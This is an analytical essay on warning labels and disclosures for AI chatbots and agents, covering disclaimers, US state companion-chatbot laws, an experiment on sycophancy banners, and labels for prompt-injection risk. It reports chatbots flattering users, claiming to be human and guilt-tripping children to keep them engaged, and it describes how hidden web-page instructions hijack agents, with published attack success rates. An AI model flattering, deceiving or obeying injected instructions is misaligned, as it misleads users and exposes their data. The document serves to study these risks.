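A fixed notice doesn't show which answers are wrong. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and its maker can flag half of the wrong ones but also flags 5% of the right ones. About 73 answers then carry a flag, and 25 of those, roughly a third, are wrong. Among the other 927, fewer than 3% are wrong. A user who checked only the flagged answers would find half of the errors with about a fourteenth of the work that "check everything" requires. People would also get used to the flag more slowly because they would see it less often. But they might check the unflagged answers,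 which contain the other half of the errors, even less than before.

All this depends on flags that track errors, and the highlighting in Bo and colleagues' experiment may not have done so. It marked words to which the model had given a probability below about 61%, with a stronger red below about 37%. This probability measures how predictable a word was, not whether the statement is true. A model may split its probability between "roughly" and "about" in a correct sentence, then give a high probability to an invented name. The researchers also deliberately made half of the logic advice wrong, so the highlighting probably reflected how easily GPT-4o could produce an argument for a given answer more than whether it would have judged that answer correct.

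Participants who saw the highlighting rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than the control group did, and spent longer on it. Their confidence rose more after they had wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they had made the right decision. With the plain disclaimer, people who followed advice on the logic questions gained less confidence from bad advice than from good.

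Bo and colleagues cite earlier work in which highlighting did reduce over-reliance when people searched for information, so highlighting may suit some tasks better than others. A fairer test would flag whole claims instead of single words, use the model's natural errors, and tell participants how often flagged claims are wrong. The experiment gives developers no reason to replace the fixed notice with coloured words, but it doesn't show that the fixed notice is better than a reliable flag.

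### New York's vetoed notice

New York came close to requiring the general disclaimer. In 2024, Meta's chatbot invented sexual harassment allegations against several lawmakers, including New York state legislators Clyde Vanel and Kristen Gonzalez, who later introduced a bill to require the notice. A notice might have made readers doubt the allegations, but it would not have stopped the chatbot from making them.

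The New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A3411B* (2025), whose Senate counterpart is S934, originally required "warnings" that a system's output might be "inaccurate and/or inappropriate". Legislators later changed "warnings" to "notices" and dropped "inappropriate". Troutman Pepper Locke's *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Warning Bill* (2026) reports that the legislature passed the bill on 9 March 2026. It would have taken effect 90 days after becoming law.

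The technology industry lobbied for a veto. In an August letter to Governor Kathy Hochul, a trade association, CCIA (2026), objected that a warning shown too often leads people to ignore it. That is a reasonable concern, but it applies equally to the notices that companies already show by choice. CCIA also complained that the bill allowed a fine of up to $1,000 for each "instance" without defining the word. If every conversation counted, a service with 10 million conversations a day could face $10 billion in fines for a single day without a notice. (The letter quoted wording that included "inappropriate", so the final penalties may have been different.)

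CCIA's constitutional argument was weaker. CCIA wrote that courts allow compulsory warnings only when the science is "absolute and incontrovertible", but Judge Callahan did not require unanimity even in the glyphosate case, and hardly anyone disputes that chatbots make mistakes.

Hochul vetoed the bill on 20 November 2026. According to Campbell, Hochul said that she supported consumer safeguards but objected to a single rule for all generative AI, which would also have covered artistic work not meant to be factual. She has a point, since the bill's definition included systems that make images, video and audio, and a warning that output "may be inaccurate" seems of little use to someone who has asked for a picture of a dragon. Vanel hopes to agree a compromise with her office in 2027. A narrower bill could cover only products that answer factual questions and require their makers to name the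 kinds of error they already know about, as OpenAI does on its help page.

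## Disclosures and sycophancy warnings on companion chatbots

The accuracy notice that Hochul vetoed concerned the answers a chatbot gives. A companion chatbot, which maintains an ongoing, human-like personal relationship with its user, can do harm even when its answers are accurate. Someone who talks to one every evening as a friend or romantic partner may come to depend on it, or may take its steady agreement as evidence that they are right.

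American states began by requiring disclosure that the user is talking to an AI, and all twelve laws that Tobey and colleagues compared include this requirement. In New York and California, two of the three states whose laws are already in effect, the notices describe what the product is but hardly mention what it may do.

### What companies have to tell users

| Law | Who gets the notice | What it has to convey | When |
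|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Every user | The user is not communicating with a human | At the start (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours |
| California, SB 243 | Users, if a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human | The chatbot is artificial and not human | No set time |
| California, SB 243 | Users the company knows are minors | They are talking to an AI; take a break | The break reminder at least every three hours |
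| California, SB 243 | Every user | Companion chatbots may not suit some minors | Wherever users reach the service |

New York's rule is simpler. The text in force, the New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025), lets the company choose the notice's wording and deliver it in speech or writing. Another bill published by the New York State Senate would have required the notice to appear in bold capitals of at least 16 points and to state that the companion is a computer program "unable to feel human emotion".

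The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires a "not human" notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human. An adult who downloads an app advertised as an AI companion may therefore never see one. The bill requires more disclosure to minors, but only if the company knows that they are minors.

Only the last notice in the table suggests a danger. It must state that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors", but it leaves out what might happen, which minors are at risk and what a parent should do. Of the four parts of a full warning, it has at most one, the word "may". The same act requires companies to maintain a protocol against content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and to take steps to stop chatbots from sending minors sexual images or urging them to have sex, so legislators clearly had particular dangers in mind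 that they left out of the notice for parents.

One reason may be that nobody knows how large the dangers are. In an analysis of a later bill on children and chatbots, the California Senate Judiciary Committee called the full effects of turning to AI instead of human connection "unknown". A statement that a chatbot is not human stays true whatever researchers find. It is also one of the few required statements that would probably survive a constitutional challenge.

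According to Tobey and colleagues, some of the other state laws require the disclosure only at the outset, while others require it repeatedly or permanently during long conversations. Five states (Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska) cover any bot that simulates human conversation, whereas most of the others cover only bots that seem human and sustain a relationship. Washington also requires companies to prevent their chatbots from expressly claiming to any user that they are human, a rule that several other states apply only to minors.

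All twelve laws also require companies to detect when a user expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm and to refer that person to a crisis service. This referral is probably the best-designed message in the laws, judged by the research on product warnings. It appears when the user is in danger, most users seldom see it, and it gives the reader something specific to do. However, it appears only if the software recognises the danger.

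From July 2027, companies in California must report each year how many of these referrals they made, and the state will publish the data. The count will not show how common referrals are among a company's users. A company with 50,000 referrals might have many users in distress, a very large number of users, or a detector that mistakes song lyrics for signs of distress.

### The attorneys general ask for warnings

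On 9 December 2025, state attorneys general (2025) asked AI companies for something closer to a warning. Law360's *2025's Most Notable State AG Activity By The Numbers* counts 42 attorneys general and 13 companies, among them Character Technologies, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Replika. Their letter concerned "sycophantic and delusional outputs", which they linked to deaths, poisonings and hospital stays for psychosis. They described sycophancy in nearly the same words OpenAI used about the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, and said their states' laws already require companies to warn users of risks.

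Two of the sixteen requests in the letter concern what users should see. One is for a permanent warning about "unintended and potentially harmful outputs", shown on the screen where people type. If a company used that phrase as its warning, users would learn little more from it than from "ChatGPT can make mistakes".

The attorneys general also want companies to notify users "promptly, clearly, and directly" after exposing them to sycophantic or delusional outputs that could harm them. This request is more promising for a product that nobody fully understands, because a company writes the notice after it has found the failure and can be specific. In May 2025, OpenAI could have told everyone who had used the flattering update what went wrong, when it happened and what to do about it: "In the last week of April, ChatGPT agreed with people too readily. Think again about any decision it encouraged."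 OpenAI could not have written that warning in March, before the update was released.

It is hard to decide which outputs call for a notice. The letter defines a delusional output as one that is false or likely to mislead, including one that makes the chatbot seem human. Taken literally, the request would require a company to notify a user of every wrong date that could do any harm, and people would soon stop opening the notices. It is also unclear whether someone who has already sent an angry letter to a sister would reconsider it after getting a notice two weeks later.

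### Three banners and a flattering chatbot

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested permanent banners much like those the attorneys general wanted. The researchers recruited 2,800 people through Prolific, an online research platform, and analysed results for 2,610. Participants read short descriptions of ambiguous disputes, such as excluding someone or getting involved in somebody else's business, until they found one very similar to something that had happened to them. They then discussed their own conflict with a chatbot, which ended the conversation after eight exchanges.

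The chatbot was a version of GPT-4o with instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". It took every participant's side, and only the banner above the chat differed:

- The control group saw no banner.
- The basic banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- The sycophancy banner identified the chatbot as AI and added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
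- The impact banner repeated the sycophancy banner and went on to mention "negative impacts on people's social relationships and well-being".

Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot and said how far they had been in the right. They also said whether they should apologise, try to improve the situation, and change something about themselves, and the researchers combined these three answers into a measure of willingness to make amends. The table gives each banner's effect compared with no banner, as Cohen's *d*, with 95% intervals for the last two rows.

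| Outcome | Basic | Sycophancy | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | Not significant | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | Not significant | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Belief that it was objective | Not significant | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | Not significant | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Quality of its replies | Not significant | Not significant | −0.14 |
| Feeling understood and cared for | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
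| Belief in being right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Willingness to make amends | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

The basic banner had no effect that the researchers could detect, which is unsurprising because the participants had probably realised they were talking to an AI. The result is a reasonable guide to people who knowingly choose a companion chatbot. It provides little evidence about people who mistake a chatbot for a human, the group California's "not human" notice is meant for.

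The two sycophancy warnings made people somewhat more wary of the chatbot. The largest effect, on moral trust, was about as large as the effect of warnings on what people bought or drank in the sugary-drink experiments. Nine of the 18 comparisons in these ratings were significant, whereas chance alone would produce about one. A few of the nine are borderline, but chance is an unlikely explanation for the effects on moral trust (*p* of about .001 or less).

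No banner had a significant effect on participants' views of their own conflict, which matter most here. People who had read that the chatbot might agree with them when they were wrong trusted it a little less, but they left the conversation about as sure of themselves as everyone else.

### How firm the null result is

As with EMA's study of the black triangle, the experiment may have been too small. Ibrahim and colleagues planned for this by setting *d* = 0.15, before the study, as the smallest effect that would interest them. They would accept that a banner had no meaningful effect on people's views of their conflict only if the whole interval lay below an improvement of 0.15. They would reject that conclusion if the interval excluded zero in the direction of improvement. Any other result would be inconclusive.

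By that rule, only two of the six comparisons rule out a meaningful effect. Both concern willingness to make amends, where the intervals allow an improvement of at most 0.14 for the basic banner and 0.09 for the impact banner. For the sycophancy banner, the interval extends to 0.17. On belief in being right, the intervals allow an improvement (a decrease) of up to 0.19 for the sycophancy banner and 0.20 for the impact banner. The basic banner is at the threshold, at 0.15 after rounding. Of the four comparisons involving a sycophancy warning, one rules out a meaningful effect and three are inconclusive. These figures fit the researchers' summary that the warnings do "not reliably reduce" the chatbot's influence, but their statement elsewhere in the paper that none of the labels reduced it is too strong.

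The experiment was large for this field, but still too small to reliably detect the small effects at issue. With about 650 people per group, the confidence interval extends roughly 0.11 either side of the estimate. If a warning truly lowered people's belief that they were right by 0.10, a study of this size would find a significant effect only about 44% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.08, the size seen for the sycophancy banner, would require about 2,450 people per group.

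The contrast between changing perceptions and changing influence is also less clear than the paper's title suggests. The sycophancy banner had nearly the same effect on perceived objectivity (−0.11) as on belief in being right (−0.08), although only the first effect was statistically significant. The contrast is more convincing for willingness to make amends, where the two warnings had effects of 0.06 and −0.01.

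Every group talked to the flattering chatbot, so the experiment can't show how much of the flattery's influence a warning removed. If the flattery had raised people's belief in being right by 0.30, a warning that lowered it by 0.09 would have undone almost a third of the increase, and would be well worth having. If the flattery had raised it by 0.90, the same warning would have undone a tenth. Adding a group that talked to a balanced chatbot would have measured the flattery's effect directly. Earlier experiments that Ibrahim and colleagues cite compared flattering chatbots with more balanced ones, and found that flattery made people less willing to repair a relationship.

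Other features of the study could have pushed the result in either direction. The researchers instructed the chatbot to take the user's side throughout, whereas ordinary chatbots flatter only some users, some of the time. Constant flattery may be easier to notice, or harder to resist. Most participants were between 25 and 44, and each had one conversation, while much of the legislation is about teenagers who may talk to the same companion for months. Over that time, the effect of the flattery could grow as users stopped noticing the banner. The researchers recorded whether participants thought they should apologise, but not whether they did.

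### Why a true warning might not help

Ibrahim and colleagues offer three explanations. Flattery may work by making people feel understood, which none of the banners reduced, while a warning may change only their considered opinion of the chatbot. People may accept that flattery sways users in general but doubt that it sways them personally. Or a warning may make people feel they understand how the chatbot works, which could make them more willing to rely on it. The study was not designed to decide between these explanations, but the figures for feeling understood are consistent with the first.

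A simpler possibility is that neither warning told readers what to do. The sycophancy banner described a danger and the impact banner added a consequence, but a reader who believed both would only feel less sure. The scaffold sign that worked included an action. A comparable banner might read, "This chatbot tends to take your side. Before you act, ask someone who knows both of you." Asking the chatbot for the other person's point of view would be quicker, but it would probably have failed in this experiment because the chatbot was instructed to see things the user's way.

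Since the early 1960s, psychologists have tested how people respond when told that someone is about to try to persuade them. *Forewarned and Forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) pooled these experiments. In 17 studies, researchers warned some participants, gave everyone the persuasive message and then measured opinions. Warned participants changed their minds less (*d* = −0.38, interval −0.48 to −0.28). This effect is at least four times as large as that of either sycophancy warning on participants' belief that they were right.

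The warnings seem to have given only partial protection. In seven comparisons, people who were warned and then received the message still ended up somewhat closer to the persuader's position than people who received no message (*d* = 0.21), although a more cautious way of pooling the studies gives an interval that includes zero.

The timing of the measurement also mattered. In 20 studies that measured opinions after the warning but before the message, people moved towards the position they were about to hear (*d* = 0.37). Wood and Quinn think people shifted early to avoid feeling gullible later. The shift almost disappeared when researchers announced that the message was cancelled.

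Warnings helped people resist a persuasive message when the topic mattered to them and they had a chance to think before the message came. Six experiments varied how much the topic mattered to participants, for instance by telling students that their university would introduce a new exam either immediately or years later. Warnings strongly increased resistance when the topic mattered (*d* = −0.92) and had almost no effect when it didn't (*d* = −0.01). In three studies that gave people an unrelated task between the warning and the message, the warning had no significant effect.

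The persuaders in the pooled studies argued against what people already believed. A student warned about the new exam, for example, thinks up arguments for her own view, and those arguments protect her. A flattering chatbot argues for the user's own view, so users who respond to a warning by defending their position end up agreeing with the chatbot even more. The sycophancy warnings had this problem even though they should have worked well on other grounds, since a quarrel with a friend or partner matters a great deal to most people and the banner stayed on the screen throughout the chat.

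Wood and Quinn found only four studies of people expecting a message they agreed with. These studies measured opinions before the message and found no significant effect, but the interval was too wide to be conclusive (−0.45 to 0.26). The older research therefore gives good reason to think that warnings can weaken persuasion, but much less reason to expect them to weaken the effect of flattery. It even suggests that the words "even when you are wrong" might make some people hold their views more firmly. The banner experiment shows no sign of that, since people's belief that they were right fell slightly.

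The one other study to test labels against flattery, Marvel and Ju's *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (2026), looked at political discussions. Ibrahim and colleagues report that it found warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that flattering chatbots cause. This finding strengthens the evidence because it comes from a different subject, but two studies that find no effect do not prove there is none, particularly if neither could have detected a small one.

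### Whether "not human" reminders can hurt

Two American researchers, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, argue in a February 2026 opinion paper that compulsory reminders, such as the disclosure in the state laws, will do little for people who have knowingly sought out a chatbot to talk to, and may deepen the distress of those who are already isolated. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises the paper.

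They reason that the effect depends on the conversation. Someone who turns to a chatbot because they have nobody else may take "this is not a human" as a reminder that they have nobody else, whereas the same notice during a chat about films would probably do no harm. Campos-Castillo raises a more serious possibility in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*, pointing to a young person who died by suicide and whose final message expressed a wish to join the chatbot in its reality. The case shows that such a wish can exist, but not that a reminder caused or strengthened it.

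The banner experiment gives some support to the first half of the argument, since the basic notice had no detectable effect on people who probably knew what they were talking to. The second half is so far a hypothesis. The experiment did not measure distress or loneliness as outcomes, and its participants were not selected for being isolated. The researchers call for studies of how reminders affect emotional dependence and what wording works best, according to Michigan State University (2026).

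*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of companion users and their well-being, found no evidence that companionship with a chatbot makes up for a lack of support from other people. Users who confided more in a chatbot companion also reported lower well-being. The study therefore recommends that systems which encourage people to confide in them state explicitly that the chatbot is not a person, has no feelings or experience, and cannot replace human care. But unhappy people may confide more, and the link between confiding and unhappiness doesn't show that a notice would reduce either.

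A better argument for disclosure is that some chatbots deny being machines. The attorneys general quote one that told a user "I'm REAL" and claimed to be blushing, and they describe others that told children they were human and felt abandoned, so that the children would stay longer. A notice corrects the false claim for those users, but if it appears only every three hours, the chatbot can repeat the claim in between. Washington's rule is better because it stops the chatbot from making the claim at all.

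The two positions are partly compatible because they concern different users. Users who think the chatbot is or might be human need to be told that it is software, while those who already know gain nothing from reminders, and a few may be harmed by them. California's law for adults roughly follows this distinction. New York's does not, so someone there who talks to a companion every day will see at least 365 notices a year and may well stop reading them.

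The three-hour reminders are timed, so one could appear in the middle of a conversation about a bereavement. However, both states require a reminder "at least" every three hours, so a company can show it earlier, at a calmer moment. The reminder could also suggest something to do, for example "I'm software, and I'd like you to have people to talk to as well. Is there someone you could ring tomorrow?" Nobody has shown that this would hurt less than the disclosure alone.

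### Restricting the behaviour instead

If warnings do little to reduce the influence of flattery, the obvious alternative is to reduce the flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that chatbots could present several points of view, or ask questions that help users think a situation through before offering any validation.

On 28 October 2026, New York Governor Hochul signed a law restricting chatbots for children, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve features that companies may not provide to minors. A chatbot must not suggest that it is human or alive, or that it feels emotions. It must not claim a personal relationship with the child, encourage secrecy, or use what it learned about the child's health or private life more than twelve hours earlier. The list also includes outputs that "engage in flattery or sycophancy". The state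 can seek up to $25,000 for each violation.

The law covers any generative AI system that holds a continuing conversation in ordinary language, with exceptions for uses such as customer service. That would include general chatbots such as ChatGPT as well as companion apps. The law also affects adults, because a company may provide the restricted features only to users it has verified are adults, and a user's own claim to be over 18 is not enough. An adult who declines the check should therefore get the children's version.

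California's newer law also goes beyond notices. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1119* (2026), signed on 10 September, amends the section of SB 243 that contains the "not human" notices and the break reminder, but not the section with the suitability notice. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the new law limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The time limits work even when a teenager ignores the break reminders. OpenAI supported the law.

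New York's approach has drawn more criticism. The Business Council of New York State argued in a May memo that the bill would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools (Bloomberg Government, *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*). Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, told the Associated Press that several of the categories are broad or undefined, and asked where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026).

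Flattery illustrates her point because the law bans it without defining it. A tutoring chatbot may presumably tell a 14-year-old "well done" for a correct proof but not for a wrong one, and it is unclear whether it may say "what a thoughtful question". The attorney general can issue rules that might settle such cases. Until then, a cautious company may make its chatbot colder than legislators intended, or keep minors out altogether, as the Business Council feared.

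Unlike a "not human" notice, a ban also requires somebody to measure the behaviour. If a chatbot sent New York's minors a million replies a day and flattered them in one out of 10,000, it would send 100 flattering replies a day. If each counted as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 million a day. That risk gives companies a strong reason to test for sycophancy before release. Adults who pass the age check may still get flattering replies. They would also still get a notice every three hours that they are not talking to a human, because the new law leaves the old one in place.

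## OpenAI's "Elevated Risk" label for unsolved security problems

New York's law removes some chatbot features for children, while OpenAI lets users decide whether to turn on certain risky features and puts a label next to the switch. The label has the words "Elevated Risk" and an icon of a shield with an exclamation mark. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), the label first appeared on 13 February 2026 in ChatGPT, the company's web browser Atlas, and Codex, an AI system that writes and runs software for programmers.

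OpenAI's help page *Elevated Risk labels* explains that a labelled feature brings risks that "aren't yet fully addressed by the industry's safety and security mitigations". The most common is prompt injection, an attack in which an AI system reads text while working and takes it as instructions. For example, a user might ask an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks as well as answering questions) to summarise a web page on which an attacker has hidden a command. The agent receives both the request and the page as text, and can't always tell which to obey. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

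### What comes with the label

Codex has no network access by default, which is safer but inconvenient because it can't look up documentation on the web. A developer who wants to change the setting sees the label on the settings screen, with an explanation of the risks and of when network access is appropriate. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* also puts the label beside a mode in which Codex works without technical restrictions and never asks for approval. OpenAI does not recommend this mode. *ChatGPT Developer mode* puts the label on a setting that lets outside tools read and change a user's data, and calls that setting "powerful but dangerous".

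The label "Elevated Risk" doesn't identify a danger, a consequence, or what the risk is higher than. The useful information is in the text around it. For the version of Codex that runs on OpenAI's servers, OpenAI's *Agent internet access* lists the risks as prompt injection, theft of code or passwords, malware or security holes in the finished program, and use of material with licence restrictions. It advises developers to allow only the sites they need, which they can list on the settings screen itself, and to review Codex's work.

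This warning is older than the label. In 2025, the software developer Simon Willison recorded nearly the same text from the Codex settings screen. The label therefore mainly added a shared name and icon to warnings that OpenAI already gave. That should help users who learn what the shield means in ChatGPT and later see it in Codex.

OpenAI offers labelled features on an "optional and early access" basis, without the standard warranties that cover its other services. It tells users to turn them on only if they understand and are comfortable with the additional risks.

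In February, OpenAI wrote that it "will remove" the label from a feature once security advances have sufficiently reduced the risk for general use. The help page has the weaker "may remove". Neither page gives a test that the feature must pass or names an outside judge. A rule based on risk makes more sense here than a fixed period like the black triangle's, because an attack may work just as well in five years. But OpenAI decides when its own product is safe enough. The label may put customers off, which is a reason to remove it early, but removing it would presumably bring the feature under the usual warranties, which is a reason to wait.

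### Why nobody can state the odds

Prompt injection is a recognized danger, but how often it happens in real use is unknown. A user's chance of harm depends on how often the agent encounters an attack and how often an attack succeeds. A company can estimate the success rate by attacking its own product. How often the agent encounters an attack depends on how many attackers there are, where they plant their instructions and which sites the user visits.

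Suppose a million people use the agent and 0.3% of attacks succeed, as in the test. With that same success rate, there will be about 3,000 successful attacks a year if each user's agent meets one attack a year, but only about 30 if one user's agent in a hundred does.

Also, attackers who learn that one kind of attack no longer works will try another, whereas a drug's side effects don't change when a company finds a way to prevent them. A victim may never notice that an agent has copied private data, so even a good reporting system would miss many cases.

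### Microsoft's and Anthropic's notices

In October 2025, four months before OpenAI introduced its label, Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) warned that malicious content in a document or on the screen could override an agent's instructions and lead to data theft or malware installation. Microsoft gives the same warning in *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), a support page for people testing agents in Windows. The third notice in the table is Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, a help page for an extension that lets the company's AI, Claude, operate a web browser.

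| Part of a full warning | OpenAI, for Codex internet access | Microsoft, for agents in Windows | Anthropic, for Claude in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Prompt injection, among others | Prompt injection and unexpected outputs | Prompt injection |
| Consequence | Stolen code or passwords, unsafe programs | Stolen data, malware | Stolen data, unintended actions |
| Likelihood | None | None | "Not zero", and under 0.08% in an internal test |
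| How to avoid it | Allow only necessary sites, review the work | Understand the implications first; turn the setting off to limit access to files | Use trusted sites and a separate browser profile, avoid sensitive tasks |

Microsoft's notice is clear about the consequences but gives less practical advice. In November 2025 the company advised people to "only enable this feature if you understand the security implications", according to Windows Central's *Microsoft has issued an urgent warning to Windows 11 users*. A later version of the page omits "only" and recommends reading the information and understanding the implications. Windows also required users to acknowledge a warning before turning the feature on, according to It's FOSS's *Microsoft's New Windows AI Feature Comes With Warnings About Malware*.

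The Windows setting is off by default, and only an administrator can turn it on. That sounds cautious, but it then applies to everyone who uses the computer. If a parent enables it on a family computer, the children's accounts have it too, although the children have not seen the warning. (The setting isn't purely a source of danger, since it also gives agents a separate account and workspace that keep their activity apart from the user's.)

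Anthropic gives the most specific advice. It strongly advises against using Claude in Chrome to manage financial accounts, handle legal documents, process medical information or access work accounts with sensitive company data. Users can follow this advice without understanding prompt injection. But *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, Anthropic's product announcement, promotes the extension as a way to reach internal dashboards and vendor portals. Many of those will contain sensitive company data, so a user who follows the advice about work accounts may have to give up one of the advertised uses.

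### What a published attack rate means

Anthropic also publishes the share of test attacks that succeed. The figures in the first row come from the 2025 pilot, which used 123 test cases. Anthropic reported the other figures in August 2026. They come from a newer test with stronger attacks by professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
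|---|---|---|
| Pilot version of the extension | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Not given | 0.3% |

The safeguards for Opus 4.5 were the strongest available in November 2025. The later models had improved software that scans web content for attacks, and a second check on each action before Claude performs it. When Anthropic announced the pilot's results, Willison called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate". On the newer test, the best-protected models failed far less often, despite facing stronger attacks. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the documentation for a later model, reports that resistance to prompt injection has improved again.

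These figures are useful for comparing models on the same test. A user can see that Opus 5 resists many attacks that work on Opus 4.5, and a company can see whether its safeguards help. The figures are much less useful for estimating how often browsing sessions go wrong, because Anthropic counts only attacks that reach the model.

The same model can also get different results on different tests. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 on Anthropic's older test, even without the added safeguards, but 3.8% of attacks succeeded on the newer one. The lack of successful attacks showed that the older test had become too easy, and Anthropic retired it.

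The risk also depends on how many times an attacker can try. VentureBeat reported results for Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in a test where the model operated programs through their graphical interfaces. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had got through 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with safeguards. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, attackers would have got through about 86% of the time within ten attempts. The actual rate was lower even after 200, presumably because some test scenarios resisted nearly every attack. A label that gave only the single-attempt rate would greatly understate the danger from an attacker who can keep trying, while one that gave only the 200-attempt rate would overstate the danger from a single malicious page.

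Attack success rates also depend on the setting. In the same report, no attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. For Opus 4.8, released in May, VentureBeat gives a success rate of 7.03% for single attempts in a coding environment, or 2.09% with safeguards. Anthropic's help page for browser users gives a rate of less than 0.08% for the same model. A browser figure is appropriate on that page, but readers could easily mistake it for a general measure of the model's security.

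The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios were independent, up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable by the 3/*n* rule. This bound does not cover new kinds of attack. At the Black Hat USA security conference in 2026, researchers disclosed a weakness in five AI browsers and browser agents. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, an attack on Claude in Chrome exposed the victim's email and files.

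Anthropic acknowledges on its help page that "the risk is not zero" and that new attacks may fall outside its tests. For most users, this warning and the list of tasks to avoid are probably more useful than the 0.08% figure.

### What people do when a warning interrupts them

Web browsers provide much better evidence on security warnings than most of the laboratory studies of product labels, because researchers can record what people do when they believe the danger is real. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed 25.4 million warnings shown in Firefox and Chrome, mostly in May and June 2013, to users who had agreed to share usage data. The table shows how often users continued to the site despite a warning.

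| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware: the site may infect the computer | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing: the site may trick people into giving away passwords or other details | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL: the browser can't verify that the connection is secure | 33.0% | 70.2% |

In five of the six cases, most people heeded the warning. Earlier laboratory studies had found that people clicked through connection warnings much more often, but in one of them over 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them to continue. Some felt safe there, and others wanted to finish the task.

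Nearly all malware and phishing warnings were correct, but ignoring a connection warning was not always a mistake, because many were triggered by harmless sites with faulty settings. The browser data could not distinguish these false alarms from real attacks. Chrome also repeated a connection warning on every visit, while Firefox by default remembered a user's decision to trust a site. The repeated warnings may have raised Chrome's figure, because each return visit counted again and people grew tired of them.

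Akhawe and Felt found other signs of fatigue. Chrome users clicked through the most common type of connection warning 81.8% of the time, and about half of those clicks came within 1.7 seconds. They clicked through warnings about expired security certificates, which are rarer, 57.4% of the time, and half of those clicks came within 2.7 seconds. The two errors differ in other ways too, so repetition may not explain the whole gap.

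Chrome users opened the "Help me understand" link on only 1.6% of connection warnings. This suggests that few users may read the guidance for the Elevated Risk label, which OpenAI often puts behind a "Learn more" link. The Codex settings screen avoids this problem by showing the main risks directly.

The other concerns technical skill. Among Firefox users, 18.2% of those on Linux, an operating system popular with programmers, clicked through malware warnings, compared with 7.1% of those on Windows. For phishing warnings, the figures were 34.8% and 8.9%. Among Chrome users, however, those on Linux were less likely than those on Windows to click through malware warnings. Still, the Firefox figures are a reason to doubt that programmers will treat the label on Codex with special care just because they understand computers.

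### Design, defaults and repetition

Google later redesigned Chrome's connection warning. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) describes the new version, which had shorter, less technical text, made the safe choice a bright blue button, and hid the option to continue behind a link marked "Advanced". To separate the effects of the text and the design, the researchers randomly showed different versions to users of pre-release Chrome.

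| Version | People who did not continue to the site |
|---|---|
| Old text, old design | 30.9% |
| New text, old design | 32.1% |
| New text, new design with a grey background | 58.3% |
| New text, new design with a yellow background | 53.3% |

The new design nearly doubled the share of people who stayed away, but the new text made almost no difference. In a separate survey, people saw the text and chose between two answers about what might happen if they ignored the warning. Only 49.2% chose correctly with the new text, about the same as guessing, compared with 37.7% with the old text. The redesign therefore made people safer without giving most of them a better understanding of the danger.

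The effect also lasted. When Google released the new warning to everyone, the share of people who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later. Most users saw no more than one of these warnings a month, which may be why they didn't become habituated to them. Attention can fade quickly when warnings come close together. In 2015 Bonnie Anderson and colleagues reported that brain scans showed a sharp drop in activity in visual areas the second time people saw the same security warning, and that changing a warning's appearance made the drop smaller.

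The studies all concern browsers or similar software, so they are indirect evidence about AI agents. A browser warning interrupts someone who is about to visit a particular suspicious site, whereas the Elevated Risk label appears when a developer changes a setting, perhaps weeks before the agent encounters an attack. The developer probably won't see the label often enough to grow tired of it, but may have forgotten it by the time an attack happens.

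Requests for approval are more like browser warnings. Codex asks before it leaves its permitted workspace or uses the network, unless the developer has changed those settings. These requests come at the right moment, but a developer who sees dozens a day may start to approve them without reading them. By default, Claude in Chrome now automatically approves actions that its software judges safe, though users can choose to approve each one themselves. Software checks aren't subject to fatigue, but they can miss the same problems as the model they check, and the user no longer sees most of the decisions.

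### Who should carry the risk

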